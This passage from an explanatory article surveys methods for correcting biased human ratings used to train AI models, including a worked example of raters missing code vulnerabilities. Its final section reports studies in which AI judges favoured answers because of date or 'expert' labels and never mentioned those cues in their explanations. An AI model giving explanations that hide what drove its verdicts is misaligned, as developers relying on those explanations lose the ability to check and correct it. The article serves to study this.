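The questions also had known answers, and the biased option was designed to be wrong, whereas choosing a longer answer isn't always a mistake. For the correction to work, the detector has to recognize the bias. On CogBias, it was more than 85% accurate for 21 types of bias, and for each of these the final model answered correctly over 80 percentage points more often than with β fixed. For the four types where the detector was less than 55% accurate, the improvement was at most one point.

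Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model decide which human preferences to trust risks paternalism. They argue that their method is justified because it intervenes only where psychologists have long found that people choose less rationally. This argument is stronger for correcting people's errors about probability than for correcting their taste in writing.

### Modeling what the rater believes

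Lang and Forré's belief model represents what a rater thinks an answer contains, which the methods described so far don't do. In one of their examples, evaluators judge computer code by whether it works, how simple it is, and whether it has syntax errors or security vulnerabilities.

Suppose an evaluator gives working code 2 points and subtracts 5 for a vulnerability. They see two working programs, each with a vulnerability, but notice only one of the vulnerabilities.

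| | What the evaluator believes | Rating | Rating if they had noticed everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | Works, has a vulnerability | −3 | −3 |
| Program 2 | Works, has no vulnerability | 2 | −3 |

A learner given these beliefs can infer from the second rating that working code adds 2, and from the difference between the ratings that a vulnerability subtracts 5. It can then correct the rating of the second program to −3, even though the evaluator never noticed the vulnerability. If the evaluator had missed both vulnerabilities, the learner couldn't infer from the ratings how much the evaluator dislikes them. It could even conclude that vulnerabilities are good without contradicting any of the ratings.

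The same approach could work for the medical answers. If raters choose accurate answers when they can check the facts, and the developer knows that they believed A was accurate, their choice of A is evidence that they value accuracy. The developer would have to know both what A gets wrong and what the raters believed about A. Asking raters how likely each answer is to be correct would give some evidence of their beliefs, though their estimates are judgments too.

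### What the corrections leave out

| Method | What it assumes about the rater | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Length and style control | A fixed weight on each measured cue | Real choices, without correct answers to compare them with |
| Annotator reliability | A fixed probability of each kind of vote, given the true preference | Real ratings and benchmark scores |
| Separating spurious factors | A reward that depends on some of the text's hidden factors | Text with spurious patterns the researchers had created |
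| Variable β | A different level of consistency for each choice | Simulated choices with known answers |
| Evaluator beliefs | Beliefs about what the AI system did, and values for each feature | Theorems and hypothetical examples |

None of these methods is a full observer model, with noise, a prior and a loss function. Lang and Forré's model comes closest. In one version, the evaluator's belief is a probability distribution over what the AI system may have done, and this distribution can come from a prior and a likelihood. But for their main results, they take the beliefs as given and assume the evaluator can report an exact score, so they leave out response noise and the losses from different errors. Without new ratings, the other methods can't predict how a shorter time limit would change the cue weights.

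None of these studies both tested a correction on real people's ratings of AI answers and independently measured the raters' bias. A developer could do this with medical answers that pharmacists have checked. Editors could vary the length of each answer without changing its advice, and raters could compare the answers under different time limits. The developer could then tell some raters which answers are accurate and have them choose again. A good correction, fitted only to the first choices, should predict the second ones. If informed raters still prefer longer answers that are equally accurate, the correction should preserve that preference.

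### Cues that AI judges don't mention

Developers increasingly use language models to judge AI answers, but these judges respond to irrelevant cues too. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, gave two models 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of stories, with made-up labels stating who had written each text or when. GPT-4o chose the first answer to a factual question 72% of the time when its label said 2025 and the other's said 1950, but 42% when the researchers swapped the labels. It also favored answers with an "expert" label. Neither model mentioned the labels in its explanations.

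Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, found similar effects of dates in six judges, all now older models. Four never mentioned the dates when explaining their choices on factual questions. Gemma and Qwen mentioned them in about half their explanations, but swapping the dates still changed their verdicts substantially. A recent date could be reasonable evidence that a factual answer is up to date, but it is harder to see why it should make a story better. Swapping the dates on the stories changed Claude 3 Haiku's rate of choosing the first text by 71 percentage points, and its explanations never mentioned the dates.

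A developer who uses a language model to detect bias in human ratings therefore can't rely on the model's explanations to show what influenced its verdicts. Changing one cue at a time and comparing the verdicts is a more direct test.
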